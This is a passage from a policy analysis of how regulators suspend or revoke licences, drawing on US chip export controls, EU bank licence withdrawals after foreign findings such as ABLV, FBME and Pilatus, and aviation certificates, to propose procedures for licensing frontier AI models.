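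DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores the day before the order, though people who had installed it could reportedly still use it. The Garante did not announce a list of conditions like the one it gave OpenAI. Agreeing on one would have been hard with companies that denied its authority over them. A regulator in that position depends on app stores and internet providers to enforce its order, and they have no stake in contesting the evidence.

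Italy would find it harder to repeat the ChatGPT order today. OpenAI had no office in the EU in early 2023, so each country's data-protection authority could act independently. OpenAI has since made Ireland its European base, so the Irish authority now leads cases about how the company handles personal data. Italy's authority, the Garante, could still take urgent measures under EU data-protection law, but for at most three months. The Commission's new rules on interim measures for AI models set no such limit.

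## Export authorisations for chips and data centres

The European Commission can order a model off the market, but it does not license models. Compute providers depend much more directly on official permission, because American companies design most of the chips that train frontier models, and a data centre abroad often needs a US export authorisation to get them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rules Lutnick used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, can take away these authorisations, usually without a hearing.

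### The bureau's powers

The bureau's simplest power is in section 750.8 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets it revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice. The section sets no standard of proof or time limit. If a provider has received 6,000 of 10,000 licensed chips, revocation stops the export of the other 4,000 but does not require anyone to return the 6,000.

A temporary denial order under section 766.24 can cut a company off from all goods the regulations cover, whatever licences it holds. An assistant secretary issues the order without hearing the company. The bureau must show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent violation", but a likely violation can count as imminent even if it is not close in time.

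The bureau can also put a foreign company on the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send it controlled goods, and often will not get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) describes the standard for listing as "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is acting or might act against US security or foreign policy interests. A committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove it, so a single department can block removal.

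| Measure | Maximum length | How the company can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension or revocation of a licence | None | Appeal within 45 days to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau |
| Temporary denial order | Usually 180 days, renewable | Appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, whose recommendation goes to the Under Secretary |
| Entity List | None | Ask the committee for removal |

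Appeals against temporary denial orders are quick, with 10 working days for the judge to make a recommendation and five more for the Under Secretary to decide. But the bureau can keep an order in force for years by renewing it. It first issued one against Mahan Air, an Iranian airline, in 2008 and was still renewing it 15 years later.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the bureau from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on judicial review and the warning that licence holders normally receive. A company cannot ask a judge to decide whether its listing was arbitrary. It can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Act did not allow the bureau to list it over alleged forced labour, and the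 federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States may not be able to claim due process, so *Barchi* and *Ralls* might not help a data centre in Singapore.

The 2018 Act requires a formal hearing before the bureau revokes a licence as a penalty for breaking the rules. But section 750.8 lets the bureau revoke the same licence without notice if it does not call the revocation a penalty, so a company that has done nothing wrong can get less of a hearing than one accused of breaking the rules.

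### Samsung and SK Hynix lose a standing permission

Validated End-User status lets a named foreign plant receive approved American goods without its suppliers having to apply for licences. In 2023, the Biden administration expanded the programme so that a few foreign chipmakers could equip their Chinese plants. On 29 August 2025, the bureau announced that it would remove three of these plants from the programme. They were a Samsung plant, an SK Hynix plant and a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

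The Bureau of Industry and Security did not accuse either company of wrongdoing. Its legal notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), reports that an interagency committee decided to revoke the plants' authorisations but gives no reasons. The bureau gave its reasons in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), objecting that no American-owned plant in China had the same privilege. Because this was a change of policy, a hearing about the companies' conduct would have been irrelevant. Public consultation would have been more useful, but the 2018 Act exempted the bureau from that too.

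The bureau gave the companies 120 days to obtain ordinary licences. It said it would let them keep existing plants running but not expand capacity or upgrade technology, and it expected about 1,000 extra applications a year. The government eventually gave each company an annual licence for chipmaking equipment in 2026. Reuters reported this in Business Standard on 30 December, the day before the old status ended. The companies apparently spent nearly all of the long notice period without knowing what would replace their permission.

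Samsung and SK Hynix still needed yearly licences for American equipment in October 2026, when Коммерсантъ's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026) reported that they were modernising their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory chips. Samsung said it was working closely with Washington, so the government may have softened its position on upgrades. Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026) reported that both were increasing equipment spending through 2027 even as their future access to Western tools became less predictable. A company that is unsure of next year's licence has a good reason to buy early, which somewhat weakens the control that yearly licences are meant to give the government.

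Officials can also let an annual licence expire by not acting on a renewal application, because the bureau is exempt from the rule that keeps other federal licences in force during a renewal review.

### Megaspeed: two years from investigation to listing

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was a major customer of Nvidia. In 2024, American authorities began investigating whether it had diverted AI chips to China. According to the official chronology summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia added Megaspeed to a list of companies it would not sell to. The Justice Department has since taken charge of the criminal case.

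The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. By then, according to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the accusation groundless. Megaspeed has said that it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls.

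Nvidia cut Megaspeed off about 17 months before the government did. That left Megaspeed with no official decision to appeal, and it did not stop anyone else from supplying the company. If the evidence was strong enough, a temporary denial order in mid-2025 would have been better for both sides, because it would have bound every supplier and given Megaspeed a quick appeal.

Criminal investigators sometimes have good reason to wait, since an order can alert a suspect. But *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the department had not added any company to the list since October 2025, which suggests that its reluctance was not limited to Megaspeed. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents handed over the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The department says it followed proper procedure, and House Democrats are investigating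 whether Nvidia influenced it. The listing rules did not require officials to decide by a particular date or to explain why they had not acted.

The listing took effect as soon as the department made the rule available for public inspection, two days before formal publication. It also covered six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that officials linked to Megaspeed. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that had lent Megaspeed money. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Even if that is true, it may not be enough to overturn the listing, because the committee can list a company for posing a risk. Alibaba has few ways to challenge the decision, though it has promised to use "all legal avenues".

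A separate rule would have automatically extended the list's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The bureau suspended this rule for a year after trade talks with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*), and has since extended the suspension to January 2027. While the rule is suspended, officials have to find and name each subsidiary.

It is unclear how much the listing changed for Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that it has essentially no effect on purchases of Nvidia chips, because most are made in Taiwan and the department left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* responds that a different rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and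 that officials will now refuse Megaspeed a licence by default. That seems right for the most powerful chips, though weaker ones may still get through. The listing does not require Megaspeed to return or switch off the chips it already has.

### When a foreign government refuses an inspection

The bureau sends officials abroad to check that buyers are using American goods as they promised. In some countries, including China, these visits need the host government's cooperation. In October 2022, the bureau adopted a two-step policy for governments that withhold it.

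If the government prevents a check for 60 days after the bureau requests it, the bureau starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. Once the company is listed, suppliers can't use licence exceptions, and they need a signed statement from the company before sending it goods that don't require a licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, the bureau starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Officials still have to approve each listing.

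This is a cross-border trigger in which the foreign authority makes no finding. Suppose a data centre in such a country is willing to admit inspectors, but its government blocks the visit over an unrelated trade dispute. The company can't consent on its government's behalf, and proof of its good behaviour would not replace the inspection the bureau wants. The company is in much the same position as the careful developer whose country loses its certificate under Trager and colleagues' proposal.

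There is still a good case for the first step. The bureau can't tell whether the chips are where they should be, and if a refusal had no consequences, a government could protect smugglers by refusing every visit. The Unverified List makes trade harder without ending it, and a company can leave the list once a check confirms its details. WuXi Biologics, a Chinese drug manufacturer, had two units added to the list in February 2022 and both removed by the end of the year, after inspections. The policy also seems to have made China more cooperative. In December 2022, the bureau removed other Chinese companies from the list because checks had gone ahead. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks.

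The second step is harder to defend when the company has cooperated. After 120 days, the bureau knows no more about the company than on the first day, but it may impose a measure designed for companies it has specific reasons to suspect. Removal then needs a unanimous vote. Before the second step, the bureau could let the company offer other evidence, such as an independent audit or data showing where its chips are. Such evidence should become easier to get, because Nvidia now plans to make some overseas cloud providers verify their chips' locations. If a hostile government forbids that as well, the bureau might reasonably go ahead. It should still record that the reason was a lack of access, so that customers and banks do not take the listing as proof of smuggling.

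### A new licence for rented computing power

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule released on 16 November 2026 and in force three days later. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

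The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. That is small for a company training frontier models, and a data centre has to count the capacity it provides across all linked sites. Officials decide applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts.

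The rule can also affect chips that a data centre bought lawfully years ago. If the operator starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips never leave the building. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier guidance that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported the House bill on remote access, so it seems to have shared the doubts about its power. Regulating the use of the chips instead of the service gives the bureau a better argument that it stayed within the existing Act, but a data centre could reasonably dispute this.

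Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), they must have the licence by 17 February 2027, and a pending application is not enough. The bureau's general deadline for resolving an application is also 90 days, and officials can pause that period in some circumstances. A data centre that applied on the first day could therefore miss the deadline through no fault of its own, and one that took a month to study its customers will probably miss it. The bureau should let existing services continue until it decides, at least for operators that applied promptly and disclosed their customers.

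The 90-day provision also covers data centres providing a "significant volume" of computing power, a term the bureau does not define there. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) reads it as the same 12 million threshold, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the meaning unclear. An operator near the threshold may have to choose between applying for a licence it doesn't need and losing access to American chips.

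The burden of proof also shifts to the supplier, which must ask how a data centre checks its customers and their ultimate owners. If the data centre can't or won't answer adequately, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. The presumption makes sense when a data centre is hiding its customers, but privacy law or a confidentiality clause could also keep an honest operator from answering. That operator would lose its chips because its supplier was worried, and it would have no government decision to contest.

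The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can keep importing chips without a licence, while a local competitor needs one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a licence requirement with a narrower exemption for pre-approved companies.

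Commerce also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, a lower status in the export-control system and other penalties. This extends the inspection policy's approach to whole countries but sets no fixed periods, so a data centre operator in Thailand would not know how long its government had to improve enforcement before the bureau acted.

### The chip bills

The most drastic proposal in Congress is to end licences by statute. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced on 30 April, would terminate every existing licence to export advanced data-centre chips to companies based in China and a few other countries. It provides for no notice, hearing or winding-down period. The bill could affect a large number of chips, as Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped.

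The bill would then require officials to refuse every new application within one business day. The refusals would continue until 14 days after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the Secretary could prolong the ban by not finishing it. The most powerful chips would stay banned even after the 14 days.

The bill would also create a status for "trusted" American companies, which could send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without a licence. They would have to meet security standards, check their customers, keep most of their computing power in the United States and pass a yearly audit or attest that they comply. The Under Secretary would have to write rules for granting this status, but the bill does not require any for suspending or removing it. If an auditor reported that a trusted company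 had stopped checking its customers, officials would have to decide without a set procedure whether its data centres could keep receiving chips during the investigation. Congress could instead borrow the EU's rules for failing certifiers, which require the authority to decide quickly which of their certificates remain valid.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would help produce evidence for suspension and revocation cases. It would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and licence holders to report credible signs that chips had been moved or tampered with. It would leave the consequences largely to the existing powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security. A missing location signal could mean smuggling or a broken network connection, so the bureau should check the cause before suspending a licence.

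Neither bill has become law. The Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act was still in committee when BillTrack50's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) recorded its status. By 1 December, lawmakers were circulating revised text from both bills, which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. The new version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them from China.

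### What happens to the tenants

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has three tenants. A Chinese AI company rents 1,000 H100s, a hospital group runs diagnostic software, and a British start-up is halfway through training a model. Only the Chinese company's use requires a licence under the November rule.

If the operator doesn't get that licence by February, it can probably solve the problem by cutting the Chinese company's capacity below the threshold, which wouldn't affect the other tenants. The Chinese company would lose some of its computing power even though only the operator can apply for the licence. It could probably move its model elsewhere, because the November rule also repealed a control on exporting model weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Its contract might not specify who pays for the interruption.

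If the operator keeps serving the Chinese company and the bureau puts the operator on the Entity List, the other tenants suffer. The operator's machines would keep running, but it would struggle to replace failed chips, and the start-up might have to finish training on a shrinking cluster. A temporary denial order would be worse, since these orders normally also forbid others to service the operator's American equipment. The hospital group could lose software it relied on, even though it knew nothing about the Chinese company.

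Tenants have no role in any of these procedures. When the November rule took effect, the bureau gave shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive, but no general equivalent covers a training run in progress when an operator loses its access. The Commerce Department has protected customers better under a separate programme for risky technology suppliers. It barred RETN, a network company, from providing internet and cloud services to American customers from 1 January 2027 and ordered it to notify them by 2 December, according to a later notice listed on PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

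A month's notice would help the hospital and the start-up, but it would also give a smuggler time to move the chips. The bureau could avoid this by immediately freezing the suspect tenant's account and the movement of hardware, while letting suppliers maintain the machines for everyone else for 30 days. The operator would need to keep the start-up's saved weights available during that time, and the start-up might need a short extension if its training run was nearly finished. If the operator were the suspect, someone independent would have to supervise the site, which is expensive but much cheaper than making every tenant start again.

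## Bank licences withdrawn after a foreign finding

Export officials can restrict a data centre because its host government refused an inspection. In banking, a finding in one country has led to the loss of a licence in another. Three banks lost European licences after American officials accused them or their owners of financial crime.

American accusations matter this much because a foreign bank needs a correspondent account to move dollars through the United States. This is an account at another bank, which makes and receives payments on the foreign bank's behalf. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) forbid American banks to provide one. FinCEN needs only "reasonable grounds" for concluding that the foreign bank is a "primary money laundering concern".

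In the euro area, only the European Central Bank (ECB) can withdraw a bank's licence, which EU law calls an authorisation. National supervisors inspect the smaller banks and can propose a withdrawal.

### ABLV: ten days from accusation to failure

In February 2018, FinCEN accused ABLV, Latvia's third-largest bank, of large-scale money laundering and proposed to cut off its correspondent accounts.

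| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2018 | FinCEN announces its finding and the proposed ban |
| 23 February 2018 | The ECB determines that ABLV is failing or likely to fail |
| 17 April 2018 | Last day for comments on FinCEN's proposal |
| 12 June 2018 | ABLV enters liquidation with the Latvian regulator's approval |
| 11 July 2018 | The ECB withdraws the licence |
| 27 September 2024 | FinCEN withdraws the finding and the proposal |

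The ban never took effect. But other banks often stop dealing with the targeted bank as soon as FinCEN announces a proposal, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN names Latvian bank primary money laundering concern* (2018). ABLV's depositors also rushed to withdraw their money. Latvia's central bank lent the bank €97 million and then another €200 million, as LSM's *Regulator steps in on ABLV bank, 470 million euro payout looms* reports, but the loans did not save it.

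The ECB said it declared ABLV failing because the bank lacked cash. RFE/RL's *Latvian Bank To Be Dissolved Amid Charges Of Illicit Deals* quotes its statement that ABLV was "likely unable to pay its debts or other liabilities as they fall due". The ECB could act on the cash shortage that FinCEN's finding had caused without deciding whether the finding was true.

This left ABLV with no useful way to contest the accusation. It could send comments to FinCEN, but the deadline fell almost eight weeks after the ECB had declared the bank failing. It could have sued over a final rule, but FinCEN never issued one. In Europe, it could have argued that it had enough cash, but that would not have addressed whether it had laundered money. By the time the ECB withdrew the licence, ABLV had been in liquidation for a month.

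FinCEN took more than six years to withdraw its proposal, and did not admit a mistake when it did. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2024) explains that the bank no longer posed a threat because it had lost its licence and was nearly liquidated, and because Latvia had tightened its laws. Latvian authorities had also found evidence in ABLV's records that supported the accusation, and the bank's owners and senior managers faced criminal charges. FinCEN may well have been right in 2018, but ABLV closed before anyone had considered its response, and the withdrawal of the finding did not restore its licence or its business.

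### FBME: a court victory that did not save the licence

FBME was chartered in Tanzania but did most of its business through a branch in Cyprus. Because the branch belonged to a non-EU bank, the Central Bank of Cyprus rather than the ECB supervised it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2014 | FinCEN makes its finding, and publishes it with a proposed ban a week later |
| July 2014 | The Central Bank of Cyprus takes over the branch |
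| 29 July 2015 | FinCEN issues a final rule, due to take effect on 28 August |
| 27 August 2015 | A US judge blocks the rule |
| 6 November 2015 | The judge returns the rule to FinCEN, at its own request |
| December 2015 | The Central Bank of Cyprus revokes the branch's licence |
| 2016 | FinCEN issues a second final rule, which the judge keeps on hold |
| April 2017 | The judge upholds the second rule |

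FinCEN alleged that FBME's customers had links to a financier of Hezbollah and to a front company for a Syrian weapons agency. It also counted at least 4,500 suspicious transfers worth at least $875 million. FBME replied with 28 pages of comments and six later submissions.

The judge, Christopher Cooper, examined the classified evidence and thought FBME was unlikely to show that the finding was arbitrary. He still blocked the rule because of how FinCEN had made it. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *FBME Bank Ltd. et al v. Lew et al* (2015), FinCEN had relied on unclassified documents that it never showed the bank, including a blog post that linked FBME to a fake-antivirus scam. FinCEN argued that these documents would have given FBME a misleading picture because so much of the evidence was secret. Cooper replied that relying on secret evidence strengthened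 the duty to disclose everything else.

He also faulted FinCEN for not considering a milder measure. The statute lets FinCEN attach conditions to a correspondent account instead of banning it, and FinCEN never explained why conditions would not work. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by taking a model offline without explaining why blocking the dangerous requests would not be enough.

The ruling came 13 months after the finding. By then, American banks had closed FBME's accounts and banks elsewhere had frozen about $800 million of its money, according to the bank. This made it easier for Cooper to pause the rule, because a bank that could not use dollars posed little immediate danger to the American financial system. It also meant the pause could do little for FBME. The government pointed out that the bank had not named any transaction that the pause would allow. But the pause offered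 some protection, because Germany's Commerzbank had said it would close FBME's accounts, which held $132 million, once the rule took effect.

On 3 August 2015, the Cypriot regulator wrote that the final rule "precludes any prospect" of the branch resuming normal operations, which suggests it was relying on the rule's consequences. But it later indicated that it would probably act against FBME whatever the American court did. Cooper therefore could not conclude that blocking the rule would protect the Cypriot licence. The Central Bank of Cyprus revoked the licence while the rule was still on hold.

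FBME's case shows how hard it is for a bank to defend its licence when the accusation comes from another country. The bank could challenge FinCEN's evidence in Washington, but the judge there had no authority in Cyprus. In Cyprus, a regulator could reply that the branch had stopped functioning, whoever was to blame.

FinCEN reopened the case for comments and reached the same conclusion. In 2016, Cooper kept the second rule on hold until FinCEN answered the bank's "significant comments", as Courthouse News (2016) reported. He upheld the rule the following year, so FBME's challenge improved the procedure without changing the result.

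### Pilatus: an owner's arrest

Pilatus was a small private bank in Malta with a single owner, Ali Sadr Hashemi Nejad. In March 2018, American authorities arrested him on charges of evading sanctions against Iran by moving more than $115 million from Venezuela through US banks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2018 | Date that the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) gives for the US indictment |
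| 21 March 2018 | The MFSA removes Sadr from his posts, suspends his votes as a shareholder and halts all transactions |
| 22 March 2018 | The MFSA puts an outsider in charge of the bank's assets |
| 30 June 2018 | The MFSA announces that it has asked the ECB to withdraw the licence |
| 5 November 2018 | The withdrawal takes effect |
| 2020 | The US criminal case collapses |
| 2 February 2022 | The EU's General Court upholds the withdrawal |
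| 8 February 2024 | The EU's Court of Justice rejects the bank's challenge without ruling on its arguments |

MFSA (2018) recommended withdrawal first on the ground that, after the indictment, the MFSA no longer considered Sadr a suitable owner. The second ground was liquidity. Business Recorder quotes the MFSA's complaint that Pilatus had been "persistently breaching the liquidity coverage required by law" since the indictment. This ground looks less independent of the first because the MFSA had itself stopped the bank from taking deposits.

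A bank's owner must have a good reputation, and the ECB argued that a prosecution can damage that reputation even without a conviction. Customers had asked to withdraw more than 40% of the deposits, according to A&O Shearman's *EU General Court holds that indictment of a controlling shareholder may justify*, and the bank had lost its correspondent account. The ECB relied on the indictment and its consequences, so it did not have to decide whether Sadr was guilty.

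The General Court accepted the ECB's approach. By then, the American case had ended. A jury had convicted Sadr in March 2020, but prosecutors dropped the case that summer because they had failed to disclose evidence, and the judge threw out the verdict. Pilatus did not get its licence back. On the ECB's reasoning, the 2018 decision was still correct because an indictment damages a reputation as soon as prosecutors announce it.

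The bank's appeal depended on who could hire its lawyer. MaltaToday's *EU Court definitively rejects Pilatus challenge of ECB decisions withdrawing licence* reports that the Court of Justice said the General Court should have checked whether someone with authority over the bank had instructed the lawyer. The board had instructed him, but the MFSA's appointee was now in control. The Court did not think the appointee had a conflict of interest merely because the MFSA, which had proposed withdrawing the licence, had chosen him.

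This result is worrying because a company may need permission from the regulator's appointee to challenge the regulator. Kokott (2023), in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*, had treated a bank's ability to defend itself through its board's lawyer as a question of principle. If an AI regulator puts an administrator in charge of a developer, the law should leave the old board with the right to appeal and enough of the company's money to pay for an appeal.

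In November 2023, while its appeal was still pending, Pilatus also sued the ECB for damages. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Skarga wniesiona w dniu 4 listopada 2023 r* (2024), the bank seeks compensation for the loss of its licence and for the ECB's alleged failure to protect its right to a defence.

### What the EU courts let the ECB rely on

In two other cases, the ECB relied on findings by supervisors inside the EU's own system.

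Estonia's regulator inspected Versobank repeatedly and found weak controls against money laundering. In August 2016, it ordered the bank to fix them, but it found similar breaches a year later. In February 2018, it asked the ECB to withdraw the bank's licence. The ECB sent Versobank a draft decision on 6 March, received its reply on 14 March and withdrew the licence on 26 March. An Estonian court opened liquidation proceedings the next day.

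According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C‑803/21 P* (2023), the ECB based the withdrawal on the Estonian findings and then considered for itself whether a milder measure would be enough. It did not repeat the inspections. EU law requires it to take "full account" of a national supervisor's reasons, but it must also make its own assessment and can reject the supervisor's proposal.

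One of those alternatives was voluntary closure. Versobank offered to close, but the ECB refused because this would have hidden the reasons for withdrawing its licence and made the breaches look less serious. A developer facing revocation might likewise offer to retire its model. The regulator could accept, to remove the danger sooner, and still publish its findings.

The ECB also used information from Latvia. Versobank had told the Estonian regulator that it had closed its Latvian office, but Latvia's regulator reported that the office was still operating. The bank objected that it had settled this dispute with the Latvian regulator in court. But the ECB treated the Latvian breach as an additional ground for withdrawing the licence, alongside the Estonian findings.

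Versobank lost in the General Court and on appeal. It complained, among other things, that the ECB had not involved it when its main shareholder requested an internal review of the decision. The Court of Justice explained that a court can annul a decision for a procedural mistake only if the result might have been different without it. The company only has to show that a different result "cannot be totally ruled out", but Versobank offered no evidence of that. A developer relying on this rule should keep a record of what it would have told the regulator, such as a test result it had no chance to submit.

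Austria's regulator had issued a large number of orders and sanctions against Anglo Austrian AAB, a private bank in Vienna, since 2010, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the withdrawal of AAB Bank’s authorisation* (2022). The ECB withdrew the bank's licence on that basis in November 2019. The General Court's president refused to suspend the withdrawal in February 2020, and the court upheld it in 2022. Agence Europe's *EU General Court confirms withdrawal of AAB Bank’s authorisation* reports that the judges found no "manifest error" in the ECB's conclusion that AAB had broken the rules for years. Under that test, judges look for a plain mistake rather than deciding the case afresh. The Court of Justice dismissed AAB's appeal in September 2024, almost five years after the withdrawal.

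These rulings support relying on another authority's findings, but only under fairly favourable conditions. The Estonian and Austrian regulators apply the same EU rules as the ECB and must share information with it. They had also dealt with the banks for years, which gave both banks many chances to respond. FinCEN has no duty to share information with the ECB, and ABLV had ten days to respond.

Pilatus comes closest to a ruling on a finding from outside the EU, but it is a weak precedent. The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment because the lawyer lacked authority, so it never decided whether a foreign indictment is enough to justify withdrawing a licence.

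### Three weights for an outside finding

A licensing body can treat an outside finding as a reason to open a case, as evidence in the case, or as decisive. The choice determines what the licence holder can usefully argue.

| Weight | What the authority must still establish | What the holder can dispute | What follows if the finding falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a case | The whole case, from its own evidence | All of it | The case continues if the authority's own evidence supports it |
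| Counts as evidence | That the finding is reliable and, with the other evidence, sufficient | The finding's accuracy and importance | The authority decides again without it |
| Decides the case | That the finding exists and applies to this holder | Only those two points, unless the holder challenges the finding where it was made | The licence should return unless there is another ground |

In the nerve-agent case, a rival's report should be enough to open a case but nothing more. A report by an accredited auditor, or test results from a foreign regulator, could count as evidence if the developer can see how the tests worked. The third weight suits facts that officials can check in a register, such as a cancelled insurance policy. It is risky for technical judgements about a model, although the AI Act comes close to it by making one country's sales ban binding on others if no one objects.

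The Versobank and AAB findings counted as evidence, but the indictment of Pilatus's owner very nearly decided the case, because the ECB acted on the ground of his reputation, which almost any indictment would have damaged. EU rules have since given more weight to criminal charges. FinCEN says that Latvia and the ECB now consider such charges when they assess a bank's owners and managers, whatever the verdict.

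ABLV is harder to classify. FinCEN's finding had no formal weight in the ECB's decision, but it was decisive in practice because it caused the run on the bank, which the ECB then treated as a separate problem. A regulator should therefore check where each ground for withdrawing a licence came from, or it may count the same accusation twice.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of that mistake. A regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. A foreign authority then reports that the model is dangerous, and such a report is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, or 50%. Half of the developer's customers then leave because of the report. They would have left whether or not the report was true, so the probability stays at 50%. If the regulator treated their departure as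 a second independent report, it would multiply the odds by four again and reach 80%.

The same error can occur if a second country adopts the first country's finding without doing its own tests. Two regulators then appear to agree, but there is still only one piece of evidence.

### When a finding is overturned

No bank in these cases recovered its licence. The foreign actions failed or were withdrawn for different reasons, none of which proves that the original accusation was false. FinCEN withdrew its finding against ABLV because the bank had closed. Cooper blocked the first FBME rule on procedural grounds but accepted that the evidence probably supported it. The case against Sadr collapsed because of the prosecutors' conduct, without a ruling that he was innocent.

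The licensing body should therefore not restore a licence automatically whenever an outside finding is overturned. If a foreign court cancels a finding about the nerve-agent model because officials missed a filing deadline, the model can still explain how to make nerve agents. But the licensing body should have to review its decision, because the developer lost its licence partly on the basis of a finding that is no longer valid.

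Under a workable rule, the authority would state in its original decision how much weight it gave each outside finding. If a finding was later overturned or withdrawn, the authority would have, say, 14 days to decide again without it. A suspension based entirely on that finding would then end unless the authority had found another ground. A revocation is harder to undo because the company may have dismissed its staff or sold its computers. The authority could at least let the company reapply without starting from the beginning, and compensate it if the finding was false and the authority had failed to check it.

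This rule would have entitled Pilatus to a new decision in 2020, but that decision might not have restored its licence. Pilatus had gone two years without normal business, and the ECB could reasonably have asked whether it still functioned as a bank.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A bank can fail before any hearing if its depositors lose confidence in it. It promises them their money on demand but has lent most of it out, so a false accusation can leave a sound bank unable to pay. Once that happens, the supervisor has to act on the shortage of cash, even if it doubts the accusation. The ECB could not have kept ABLV open for a month while it checked FinCEN's evidence.

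Losing customers does not make a frontier model more dangerous, and the developer can resume selling it after a hearing. An AI regulator should therefore not follow the ECB's reasoning in Pilatus by treating a damaged reputation as a ground for revoking a licence. The regulator also has less excuse than the ECB for skipping its own tests, since it can halt the model for a few days while it runs them.

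Lost confidence could still ruin the developer, because compute providers and payment companies might drop it as soon as a foreign authority proposed a restriction, just as other banks dropped FBME. A regulator could reduce this risk by giving the developer a few days to respond before publishing a finding. FinCEN has good reason not to give banks such notice, since a guilty bank could move its money, but a developer can't remove a dangerous ability from the version an auditor has already tested.

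If the developer ran out of money, it might stop paying the staff who protect the model's weights from theft. That would be a safety problem whether or not the original finding was true. The regulator could have someone else guard the weights and let the developer keep its licence while it contested the finding.

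## Aviation, food, medicines and gambling: what a deadline changes

A developer that keeps its licence during a dispute still needs enough money to last until someone decides the case. In several older industries, officials can suspend a licence first and hear the holder afterwards, but the holder's wait varies widely. American law sets some deadlines for cases involving pilots and food factories, but almost none for those involving doctors and companies that handle controlled drugs. Britain's gambling regulator promises only to be reasonably quick.

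### Aviation's two deadlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies pilots, airlines, repair stations and aircraft designs. Section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the agency suspend or revoke a certificate if it decides, after an investigation, that air safety and the public interest require this. The holder need not have broken a rule, so similar wording would let an AI regulator suspend or revoke a licence when a model turns out to be dangerous through no fault of its developer.

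In an ordinary case, the holder can answer the FAA's reasons before losing the certificate. It can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency best known for investigating crashes, and the appeal puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the FAA can act without waiting for an answer and tell the Board that the order must take effect immediately. The holder then has two ways to get a quick decision:

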